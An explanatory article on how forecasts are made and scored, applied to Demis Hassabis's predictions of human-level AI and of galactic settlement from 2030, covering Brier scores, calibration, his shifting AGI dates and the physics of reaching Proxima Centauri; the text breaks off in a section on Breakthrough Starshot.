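# Forecasts of human-level AI within five years and galactic settlement from 2030: how they are made and how they have fared

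## What a forecast says and how it is scored

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI could match people within five to ten years and that galactic settlement would begin in 2030. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025), published in Fortune, reported both predictions, but its headline gave only the earlier date for AI.

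Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI with all the cognitive abilities that people have. Researchers and company heads have predicted for decades when it will arrive, much as engineers have predicted when people will first reach Mars. A reader can judge a new prediction by looking at what computers and rockets can do. The reader can also look at what exactly the forecaster claimed, how confident they were, and how often similar claims have come true. Weather forecasters and psychologists have developed a few concepts for doing this, which require only school mathematics.

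### What makes a forecast scorable

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) accused prominent pundits of appearing daring without taking any risk. He said they describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood, so nobody can later tell whether they were right. Forecasting tournaments, which Tetlock helped to run, require people to give a probability for a well-defined outcome within a well-defined time frame. Scoring a forecast also requires a resolution rule, set before the outcome is known, for deciding whether the event happened.

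Whether a forecast can be scored depends heavily on how clearly the event is defined. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, to help a grantmaking foundation decide how far to trust them. One from 1972 predicted a carbon dioxide concentration of 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against measurements. Another, from 1964, predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, recommend a test credited to Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could give a definite answer to the question without asking what it means.

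The phrase "begin to colonize the galaxy" fails the test because it names no specific event to check by the forecast's date. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a smaller example, the question of whether the robotaxi company Waymo will "expand" to London. A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they may come months apart. "Begin to colonize the galaxy" is far looser. In 2031 a supporter could cite a new rocket engine or a funded design study as the beginning, and a critic could object that there are no colonists.

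A forecast that says something "could" happen gives no probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% can say "AI could match people by 2030", and so can someone who thinks it is 90%, and neither is wrong if 2030 passes without it. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters often gave no degree of confidence, so their forecasts can't be scored properly even when the predicted events are clear. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good record for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a poor one for someone who claimed 90%.

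When a forecast gives no probability, listeners supply their own, usually a high one. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people how long a set of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to write natural sentences about the batteries. People wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, the longest time and a rare one. In a further experiment, though, people took "can" to imply that the outcome was probable. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) describe a similar result for sea levels in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*. Participants called a rise of 45 centimetres "possible" when it made up 10% of the cases they were shown, then put its chance at 50%.

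The tendency to predict extreme outcomes depends on the word used. When Juanchich and colleagues let people choose their own phrasing, most predicted an outcome in the middle of the range, but still overestimated how likely it was. Participants also rated extreme predictions as more interesting and middling ones as more useful, which may partly explain why extreme predictions reach the headlines. Even phrases that sound like a considered estimate can be interpreted very differently. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a poll by the forecasting company Good Judgment in which people took "a fair chance" to mean anything from 15% to 75%.

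A resolution rule can also go wrong. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. When the bet came due in 2021, the two sides could not agree on what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and they needed an arbiter. In another case it describes, North Korea did launch a missile, but the question resolved as "no" because the rule required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Nobody has yet written either kind of rule for galactic settlement.

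### The Brier score, calibration and base rates

The Brier score is the usual way to score a forecast that has all four parts. The score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower scores are better.

| Stated forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
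|---|---|---|
| "It will" (100%) | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| "It won't" (0%) | 1 | 0 |

A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, treats 0.25 as the baseline. A forecast that an event is certain to happen scores 0 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't.

The squaring rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she states 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she rounds up to "it will", she can expect 0.30, and if she hides behind 50% she gets 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed the score at the US Weather Bureau with this property in mind, since earlier schemes had tempted forecasters to play the system. (His original version adds the errors for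 "rain" and "no rain" together, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern figure.)

Brier also checked what is now called calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. In 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that it rained only half the time when the stated chance was between 80% and 100%, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. The forecasts were informative, because rain was more common when the stated chance was higher, but the highest probabilities were much too high.

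A forecast can also be well calibrated without being informative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which of them is more likely to be chosen. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is clearly more useful. Her Brier score is also better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

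The 1% in that example is a base rate. A forecaster starts with a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened on time. Experts often fail to improve on this starting point. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, note that experts in Tetlock's earlier work had trouble beating base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and the main economic indicators.

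How to read a Brier score also depends on the base rate of the events being forecast. Someone who always states the correct base rate *b* can expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*), as Paleka and colleagues point out. That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time, but 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster may therefore have a low average only because the questions were easy.

*Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* mentions that every event is unique in some respect, and that whether it has a reference class depends on how one defines the class. This is the standard reply to the objection that human-level AI has no reference class because its arrival would be unique. For the Hassabis claim, the class could be earlier forecasts of human-level AI, all dated forecasts of new technology, or forecasts of crewed flights to Mars. These may give different base rates,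 and there is no neutral way to choose among them, so it is sensible to look at several and see how much they disagree.

### From a probability to a headline

Futurism's *Galaxy Brain* quotes Hassabis as giving a "50 percent chance" of AGI within the next 5 to 10 years. The range leaves it somewhat unclear which year the 50% applies to, but the simplest reading is 50% within ten years. That makes 2035 his median date, the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

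What that implies for five years depends on how the 50% is spread over the decade. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly chance *f* for as long as the event has not yet occurred. The chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is then 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the formula with nuclear war. A 1% chance each year comes to 63.4% over a century, but people who add the yearly figures get 100% and people who average them get 1%.

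The AGI forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival within ten years. If the yearly chance *f* is constant, then (1 − *f*)^10 = 0.5, and *f* is about 6.7%. The chance of getting through five years without AGI is √0.5, or about 71%, so the chance of AGI within five years is about 29%. The same assumption leaves a 25% chance that AGI has still not arrived after twenty years, so it could come well after the median date of 2035.

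The yearly chance need not be constant. A forecaster who thinks several hard research problems remain would put most of the 50% late in the decade, which would bring the five-year figure below 29%, while one who expects funding for ever larger systems to run out would put more of it early.

Either way, "in just 5 years" is a different forecast, because it turns a probability of about 29% into 100%. If 2030 passes without AGI, the 29% forecast scores 0.09 and the headline scores 1. If AGI does arrive in time, the headline scores a perfect 0 and the 29% forecast scores 0.50, which helps explain why one bold forecast that comes true makes such an impression. But on the forecaster's own odds, the headline's expected score is 0.71, against 0.21 for the 29% forecast. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators confirm that a question's headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker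 claim than its resolution criteria. Fortune's headline would not have passed, since the article gives five to ten years.

### When one claim depends on another

Hassabis predicted that people would travel to the stars if the good things he expected from AGI came about first. This is a conditional forecast, which scorers normally leave unmarked when the condition fails. The probability that the condition is met and settlement of the galaxy then begins in 2030 is the probability of the condition multiplied by the probability of settlement beginning that year if the condition is met.

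Suppose, using numbers invented to show the arithmetic, that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is 0.3. If it arrives, there is a 0.2 chance that it produces a workable starship design in the time left. If it does, there is a 0.05 chance that somebody launches settlers before the end of 2030. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.003, or about one in 330. Someone who put the chance of human-level AI at 0.9 would still get less than 1% for all three, with the other two numbers unchanged. Futurism grants the invention of AGI for the sake of argument and questions the step from there to the galaxy.

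A sceptic can make almost anything look impossible by dividing it into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities. To guard against this, each probability after the first must assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, since success in one may make the next much easier. For example, 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 gives a 24% chance for the whole chain, though no chain can be more likely than its least likely step. The product also covers only one route. If people could reach the stars without human-level AI, forecasters need to estimate that route separately and add it to the total.

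### Why long-range forecasters learn slowly

Events forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten, so one such failure doesn't make the forecast wrong. A single result is almost no evidence about calibration. Suppose one forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time and another's only 60% of the time. Over ten questions, luck typically shifts the share of hits by about 15 percentage points, more than the 10-point difference between the forecasters. Over a hundred questions, luck shifts it by only about 5 points, and the difference begins to be detectable.

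Even a hundred questions may provide less evidence than they seem to if their answers are correlated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts about American politics in 2025 that all depend on who won the 2024 election. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well or very badly on all of them, and is more likely to finish first than a rival who honestly allows for either result. The winner of one 2022 contest admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. Predictions about AI are also correlated because they depend on the general pace of progress, so a person who gets several right in a row may only have judged that pace correctly.

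Brier's colleagues forecast rain for six-hour periods and could learn from their mistakes the same day. Tetlock and colleagues asked experts about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons in 1988 and 1997, and had to wait until 2022 to score the 25-year forecasts. Some of their questions on nuclear war will stay open until 2097.

Muehlhauser turned to old forecasts because a proper experiment on ten-year predictions takes at least ten years. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies had ever checked the results. He doubted that forecasters had much incentive to be accurate when no one planned to score their forecasts.

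## Demis Hassabis, 2025: human-level AI and the settlement of the galaxy

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Few people know more about AI research or have more to gain from its success. He has no comparable background in spaceflight, though the forecast Fortune reported in June 2025 also covered settling the galaxy.

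### What Fortune reported

Burleigh took her quotations from an interview Hassabis gave to Wired. He spoke of "an era of maximum human flourishing" in which people travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy, and continued, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030."

The word "that" could refer to the settlement or to the era. Hassabis may have expected people to set about reaching other stars in 2030, or he may have expected a period of rapid progress to start then, with star travel at some point during it, possibly much later. The second reading is far more modest and fits his other interviews better. The excerpt in Fortune doesn't make clear which he meant, so 2030 is better treated as a remark Fortune quoted from one interview than as his considered forecast.

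The excerpt also leaves unclear what "that" refers to in the quotation's opening condition, "If that all happens". In Burleigh's article, the quotation follows a remark about AI tools making workers more productive. In *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, the Futurism article that also supplied the 50% figure, Wilkins (2025) presents the condition as the arrival of AGI.

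Fortune's headline and picture caption were bolder than the quotation. The caption left out the condition and the word "begin", which made 2030 itself the era of flourishing. The headline cut the range for AGI to five years. Burleigh's text kept the range, with a "possibly", but the article omits the 50%.

Two months earlier, Fortune had reported on another DeepMind forecast under the headline *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025). The headline reads as a firm prediction, but the safety paper's authors called themselves "highly uncertain" about timing and found it "plausible" that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030. Nolan quoted both phrases in the article.

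### His other dates for space travel

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, a TIME interview from about six weeks before the Fortune article, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis for the best case for AGI. Hassabis replied that ten years on, "the optimistic view" was a world of people travelling the stars with technologies that AI had helped to create. Later in the interview he said it would take decades to build the infrastructure for mining asteroids. The two answers are hard to reconcile. Asteroids are vastly closer than the nearest star, so a society that needs decades to set up mines on them is unlikely to be settling other star systems within ten years.

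In February 2026, Hassabis told Fortune that a "new golden era of discovery" was 10 to 15 years away, or between 2036 and 2041. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts medicine, new materials and energy first in that era, with travel to the stars coming "eventually".

Three months later, Hassabis spoke at Stanford with the university's president, Jonathan Levin. According to the transcript in McDowell (2026), Hassabis said that star travel and the use of the solar system's resources would happen "in the next 10, 20, 30 years" if people got the technology right, which means between 2036 and 2056.

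Hassabis did not repeat 2030 as a date for space travel in any of these interviews, and the earliest date consistent with any of them is 2035. At Stanford, though, he gave 2030 as his date for AGI. This supports the modest reading of the Fortune quotation, in which AGI opens a new era in about 2030 and starships come later.

### The argument from AGI to the stars

Hassabis gave the fullest version of his reasoning in the TIME interview. It runs roughly as follows:

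1. Researchers build AGI.
2. AGI helps them to solve fusion, batteries and superconductors, after which energy costs "basically zero".
3. Cheap energy makes rocket fuel cheap, since anyone can split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen. This opens up space and the mining of asteroids.
4. People go on to travel to the stars.

The first step has drawn the most criticism. Wilkins wrote that many scholars doubt AGI is possible, and cited an Apple paper arguing that companies exaggerate what their "reasoning" models can do. Nolan cited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued that AI based on large language models cannot match people across all domains, partly because people can learn from a few examples and use common sense.

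These objections date from 2025, and AI has improved a good deal since. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, October 2026) describes systems that solve difficult mathematics problems and write sophisticated code but still make basic logical mistakes.

Hassabis accepts part of the criticism. In an undated video interview, *Demis Hassabis: Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, he put the chance that AGI needs further breakthroughs at about 50/50, though he expected those to build on today's models rather than replace them. He said current systems don't keep learning after their training ends, plan poorly over long periods, and can fail at elementary tasks when someone rephrases the question.

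The second step assumes that AGI could do for energy what AlphaFold did for proteins. But AlphaFold had unusually favourable conditions. As Hassabis explained at Stanford, it could learn from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over fifty years, and it had a clear measure of success. Fusion research has no comparable collection of working reactors for an AI to learn from.

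Even a correct design can take years to put into use, as Hassabis acknowledges when he talks about medicine. In the video interview he expected a complete AI system for designing drugs in five to ten years, but said that clinical trials would still take many years after that. It might be another ten years before regulators trusted AI predictions enough to skip some of the steps. A new kind of power station also has to be tested, licensed and built, and it is hard to see why that would be much quicker.

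Even if AGI speeds up the building as well as the research, as a supporter could argue, Hassabis's own estimate of the speed doesn't bring the results forward to 2030. He often says that AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and that the change will happen ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. If that is right, past engineering projects are a poor guide, but a decade that starts with AGI in 2030 still ends in 2040.

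The third step, from cheap energy to cheap spaceflight, leaves out most of the cost. Free electricity would make hydrogen and oxygen cheaper to produce, but somebody would still have to pay for the rockets, the launch sites and the plants that split the water. Hassabis's remark about decades of building applies here and is probably the best evidence against the 2030 date, because he was describing his own optimistic scenario.

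Hassabis offers no mechanism for the fourth step. Hydrogen and oxygen can fuel journeys within the solar system, but a journey to another star covers a far greater distance and takes far more energy. Wilkins finds the date impossible even if AGI arrives within a year and at once designs, builds and launches a ship that travels at the speed of light. The ship would have four years left before 2030, and the nearest star is more than four light-years away.

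That calculation rules out reaching another star by 2030, but not leaving for one in December 2030, which would be enough to justify the word "begin". Wilkins's objection works better against Fortune's caption than against Hassabis's own words, though his broader complaint that smart people get swept up in hype may still be fair.

Perrigo and the Wired interviewer also objected that rich countries already have abundance and don't share it fairly, so more of it might not help. In the Wired exchange, as quoted by Wilkins, Hassabis conceded that people have been "not good at collaborating". He told Perrigo that a new political philosophy would probably be necessary. Cooperation matters for space too, since a project that takes decades needs people who will keep paying for it.

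### Where the date for AGI comes from

The AI half of the claim is older, and its method is clearer. In the video interview, Hassabis said that he and his co-founder Shane Legg used to extrapolate the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms. When they started DeepMind in 2010, they expected AGI to take about 20 years, and Hassabis said he thinks they are "pretty much on track."

Legg (2009) published his version of the calculation before the company existed, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post reviewing his predictions. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over the previous 50 years in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. He extended the trend to about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was no longer likely to prevent AGI, and that the main question was whether researchers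 could find the right algorithms.

He had no such curve for algorithms and had to rely on judgement. He had spent the year learning neuroscience, and thought the brain was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". It appeared to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and researchers already understood this fairly well in machines. The cortex was a much harder problem, but he guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years.

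For the previous decade Legg had simply predicted AGI in 2025. In the 2009 post he gave a probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year, a mean of 2028, and a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it, which is a good reason to agree in advance on how to decide whether it has arrived.

The mean differs from the median date, because a small chance of a very late arrival pulls the mean later. In a post from 2011, which the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast read back to him in 2023, Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. For this kind of curve the three averages have a fixed relationship:

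median = mode^(1/3) × mean^(2/3)

The mode is 15 years from the start of 2010 and the mean is 18. The median is therefore 15^(1/3) × 18^(2/3), or about 17 years, which gives 2027. The same curve has a 90% range of roughly 2019 to 2040, which ends somewhat later than the range he stated.

On the podcast, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Nolan says Legg has called that year his median for decades. It is only a year away from the 2009 figures, and few people who forecast AI have kept to almost the same date for so long. Legg joked that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, even though he had only said 50%.

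Legg's forecast gave AGI a slightly less than even chance of arriving by October 2026. The fact that AGI had not arrived by then is therefore only weak evidence about whether the forecast was good.

Carl Shulman, who often writes about the future of AI, questioned the 90% range in the comments under the 2009 post. He asked how Legg could be so confident when people with similar knowledge gave very different dates. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, but admitted this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, though he doubted that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, had much to offer AGI. Shulman had the stronger argument. Legg's reasoning supported a date in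 the 2020s as a reasonable guess, but it could hardly justify giving only a 10% chance to everything outside an 18-year window.

Legg was more dramatic in person than in the post. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes a talk Legg gave in London on 31 October 2009, five weeks earlier. Legg's last slide set out "a vision of the early 2020's", a period inside his 90% range but before the year he considered most likely.

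Part of the underlying reasoning has held up fairly well. Legg told the podcast that he formed his view in about 2001, after reading a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, making any algorithm that could use them increasingly valuable. He thought that during the 2020s researchers would be able to train systems on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and by 2023 he believed this had happened.

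The founders were less successful at predicting the algorithms. At Stanford, Hassabis said that probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, worked for language. This may show that the trend in computing matters more than any particular method, because somebody was bound to find one that worked. It could also mean that a roughly correct date depended on a lucky discovery.

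The claim that the founders' forecast of AGI is "on track" is weaker evidence than it sounds. AGI has not arrived, so checking whether it is on schedule requires a new estimate of how far away it is, and Hassabis was relying on his own.

### How his date has moved since 2023

Hassabis told the video interviewer that his expectations had "not really" changed over time, but his public statements have varied more than that suggests. *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reports that he said in May 2023 that AGI could be a few years away, "maybe within a decade". In March 2025 he told NBC News that it was five to ten years away, and Tom's Guide reports that he gave the same range in December 2025.

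His forecast moved earlier during 2026. At Stanford in May he said he expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year. (The automatic transcript prints this as "20, 30 plus or minus a year".) Axios' *DeepMind CEO: AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI*, from the same month, reports that he still broadly expected 2030 but thought 2029 was possible.

In an October 2026 profile in the Wall Street Journal's magazine, Hassabis gave an estimate of two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*, the profile puts his estimate from earlier in the year at three to five years, but other outlets have cited longer estimates, so accounts differ on exactly how his forecast changed.

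| Date of statement | When he expected AGI | What he said about space | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade (by 2033) | – | Bove |
| April 2025 | 5–10 years (2030–2035) | Star travel in 10 years on the optimistic view; asteroid infrastructure in decades | Perrigo |
| June 2025 | 5–10 years (2030–2035) | "Will begin to happen in 2030" | Burleigh |
| December 2025 | 5–10 years (2030–2035) | – | Tom's Guide |
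| February 2026 | – | Golden era in 10–15 years; star travel "eventually" | Lichtenberg |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | Star travel and solar-system resources in 10–30 years | McDowell |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years (2028–2029) | – | Tom's Guide |

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the latest date in Hassabis's range slipped from 2033 to 2035. If he had kept forecasting five to ten years from the present, he could never have been wrong, because the deadline would never have arrived. In 2026 he broke that pattern, and the latest date moved about six years earlier over ten months.

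Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but "nearer and nearer" is a slightly odd thing for a forecaster to say. If Hassabis expects his next revision to bring the date closer again, he already has a reason to bring it closer now.

He also seems to have stopped giving probabilities. He gave one of 50% in 2025, but reports of the October 2026 profile include only "two to three years", which could be his median date or just a date he finds plausible. Tom's Guide used the early end of the range in its headline, as Fortune had done the year before.

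### What would count as AGI

Whether any of these dates proves right depends on what AGI means. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind had always kept to the strict definition, which covers the whole range of human cognition. His test is whether an AI system could have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from the information Einstein had. He said current AI could not come up with new hypotheses of this kind.

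Accounts of the test differ. Free Press Journal describes a system that knows nothing after 1911 and has to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article about the same profile, describes a system with the knowledge of 1901 that tries to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905, which included special relativity but not general relativity. Anyone running the test would have to choose one version and remove every trace of later physics from the training data. They would also have to avoid giving hints, which would be difficult because they know the answer.

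This test may be the wrong one for Hassabis's definition, because it measures the peak of human ability and the definition also requires breadth. Almost no human could pass it, so a system could match most people at everything they do and still fail. A system could also pass it while making elementary mistakes elsewhere, which Hassabis says a general intelligence should not do.

Legg separates these two standards. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he now sees a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. He would consider minimal AGI confirmed if a system passed a broad set of tests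 and teams of people with full access to its workings then searched for months without finding a weak point.

Hassabis's definition corresponds to Legg's full AGI, the more demanding of Legg's two kinds. The two therefore broadly agreed in 2025, even though Legg was saying 2028 and Hassabis 2030 to 2035. By October 2026 Hassabis expected full AGI at least two years before Legg's dates for it.

Other people in the field use looser definitions. Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that technologists use AGI to mean a system that does economically valuable work better or more cheaply than a person, and Hassabis called this "a great way of phrasing it". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has called the term AGI problematic and talks instead about AI that surpasses people "in almost everything". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that AGI is too loosely defined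 to evaluate scientifically. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the methods in DeepMind's safety paper could apply to more than one definition.

By Hassabis's own definition of AGI, his claim about AI is unresolved. He still places AGI in the future, and the period he gave in 2025 will not end for years.

### The Millennium Prize remark

While explaining his test to TIME, Hassabis made another forecast, which is easier to check. He was "pretty sure" that AI systems would soon be able to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. "Soon" is vague, but a solution to one of these problems is about as well defined as any event in this field.

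In September 2026, about 17 months later, OpenAI claimed a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Next Web reported in October that the company had not released the model responsible. If the claim is a full solution and mathematicians confirm it, most people would agree that 17 months counts as "soon". The company's announcement alone doesn't establish that the problem is solved. The prize can't be awarded before late 2028, because the institute's rules require a published solution, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

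Hassabis would not count solving a prize problem as achieving AGI. He brought up the prize problems to contrast solving a conjecture with coming up with one worth solving, which he said AGI must be able to do. A confirmed proof would be good evidence for his view of how quickly AI was improving at mathematics, but weaker evidence for his AGI date.

### What company leaders stand to gain

Hassabis told TIME that there had been "a lot of watering down" of the definition of AGI, and suggested that fundraising was one reason. A company that lowers the standard can promise investors an earlier date without expecting faster progress. He also said at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements, and that fundraising might be behind some of the messages the public hears.

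He offered no evidence about any particular company, and he isn't a neutral judge. A definition based on scientific discovery suits the laboratory that made AlphaFold. He also has investors to consider. According to Exame, he stepped back from running DeepMind day to day in August 2026 to become its chair and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but he still heads Isomorphic Labs. That company, which uses AI to design drugs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026.

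Money may not be the whole explanation, though, because in 2025 Hassabis gave a longer timeline than his rivals. When Perrigo told him that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI within Donald Trump's presidency and that Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026, Hassabis called such timelines "ultra-short" and kept to five to ten years. One possible reason is that he had less need than they did to impress outside investors, since DeepMind belongs to Google.

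In May 2026 Hassabis told a Google conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the new era he expects AGI to bring. He then admitted to Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative", and that he chose them to make governments, economists and the public prepare. He didn't say he had changed any dates for effect, but a speaker who wants people to prepare has a reason to mention the early end of a range, as does one who is raising money, and journalists looking for a headline tend to choose it too.

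## What starting to settle other stars by 2030 would take

If Hassabis did mean that people would start colonizing the galaxy in 2030, at least four events could count as the start: people living at another star, a probe reaching one, a probe setting off for one, or companies building the first mines and factories in space, which might later produce starships. The first two can't happen by the end of 2030, however capable AI becomes. The other two are physically possible, and how likely they are depends on how fast the probe must be, and how much industry must be built, to count as a start.

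### Distance and speed

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.25 light-years away. Explaining Science's *Breakthrough Starshot* (2026) describes it as a faint red dwarf with two confirmed planets. Nothing travels faster than light, so even a radio message would have to leave by about 1 October 2026 to arrive before the end of 2030. No ship bound for Proxima had left by then, so neither settlers nor a probe can reach another star in time.

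Time passes more slowly aboard a very fast ship. A crew travelling at 99% of the speed of light would age only about seven months on the way, but 4.3 years would still pass on Earth.

Real spacecraft are much slower than that. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres a second, and after 49 years it is roughly one light-day from Earth. At Voyager's speed, the trip to Proxima would take about 75,000 years. The table below shows what faster trips would require, ignoring the time spent speeding up and slowing down. Its last column compares the kinetic energy of a 1,000-tonne ship with the world's annual energy use, which is roughly 6 × 10^20 joules from all sources.

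| Speed | Time to Proxima | Energy per kilogram | World energy use equal to a 1,000-tonne ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 km/s (Voyager 1) | 75,000 years | 1.4 × 10^8 J | 8 seconds |
| 1% of light speed | 425 years | 4.5 × 10^12 J | 3 days |
| 10% of light speed | 43 years | 4.5 × 10^14 J | 9 months |
| 20% of light speed | 21 years | 1.9 × 10^15 J | 3 years |
| 50% of light speed | 8.5 years | 1.4 × 10^16 J | 23 years |

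### The energy bill

At a tenth of light speed, one kilogram has a kinetic energy of ½ × 1 × (3 × 10^7)² = 4.5 × 10^14 joules, or 125 gigawatt-hours. A large power station takes about five days to produce that much. A ship of 1,000 tonnes, a little over twice the mass of the International Space Station, would have a million times as much. Even that is probably too light for a ship that has to keep people alive for 43 years.

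These figures are minimums, because they assume that the launcher wastes nothing and that the ship never stops. Settlers have to stop, and a ship that brakes with a rocket must bring the fuel. The mass it needs follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

mass before braking ÷ mass after = exp(artanh(*v*/*c*) ÷ (*u*/*c*))

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates an effective exhaust speed of 8.4% of light speed for a fusion rocket and 4.0% for a fission rocket. To stop from a tenth of light speed, the fusion ship must weigh 3.3 times its final mass before it brakes, and the fission ship about 12.5 times. Braking with a fusion rocket would raise the energy needed to launch the 1,000-tonne ship from nine months of world energy use to about two and a half years, though nobody has built a working fusion rocket.

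The cheap fuel in Hassabis's argument is hydrogen and oxygen from seawater, which produce exhaust that leaves an engine at about 4.5 kilometres a second. A rocket that reached Voyager's 17 kilometres a second on that fuel alone would need a starting mass about 44 times its final mass. (Voyager 1 gained much of its speed from the gravity of Jupiter and Saturn.) To reach a tenth of light speed, the rocket would need a starting mass roughly *e*^6,700 times its final mass, far more matter than the observable universe contains. The price of hydrogen therefore makes no difference to a fast starship, which needs a different engine or a launcher that doesn't travel with it.

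A launcher for people also has to accelerate them gently. At one g, the acceleration due to gravity on Earth, a ship takes about 35 days to reach a tenth of light speed. Even a perfectly efficient launcher would need to supply about 150 terawatts throughout, around eight times the world's current rate of energy use.

### Breakthrough Starshot

The best-known plan for a fast probe saves energy by making the probe tiny. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that the technology investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot in 2016 and pledged $100 million towards a proof of concept. A rocket would carry probes into space, each with a reflective sail and weighing about as much as a paperclip. Lasers on the ground would then push a probe's sail with 100 gigawatts of light, accelerating the probe to 20% of light speed in ten minutes.

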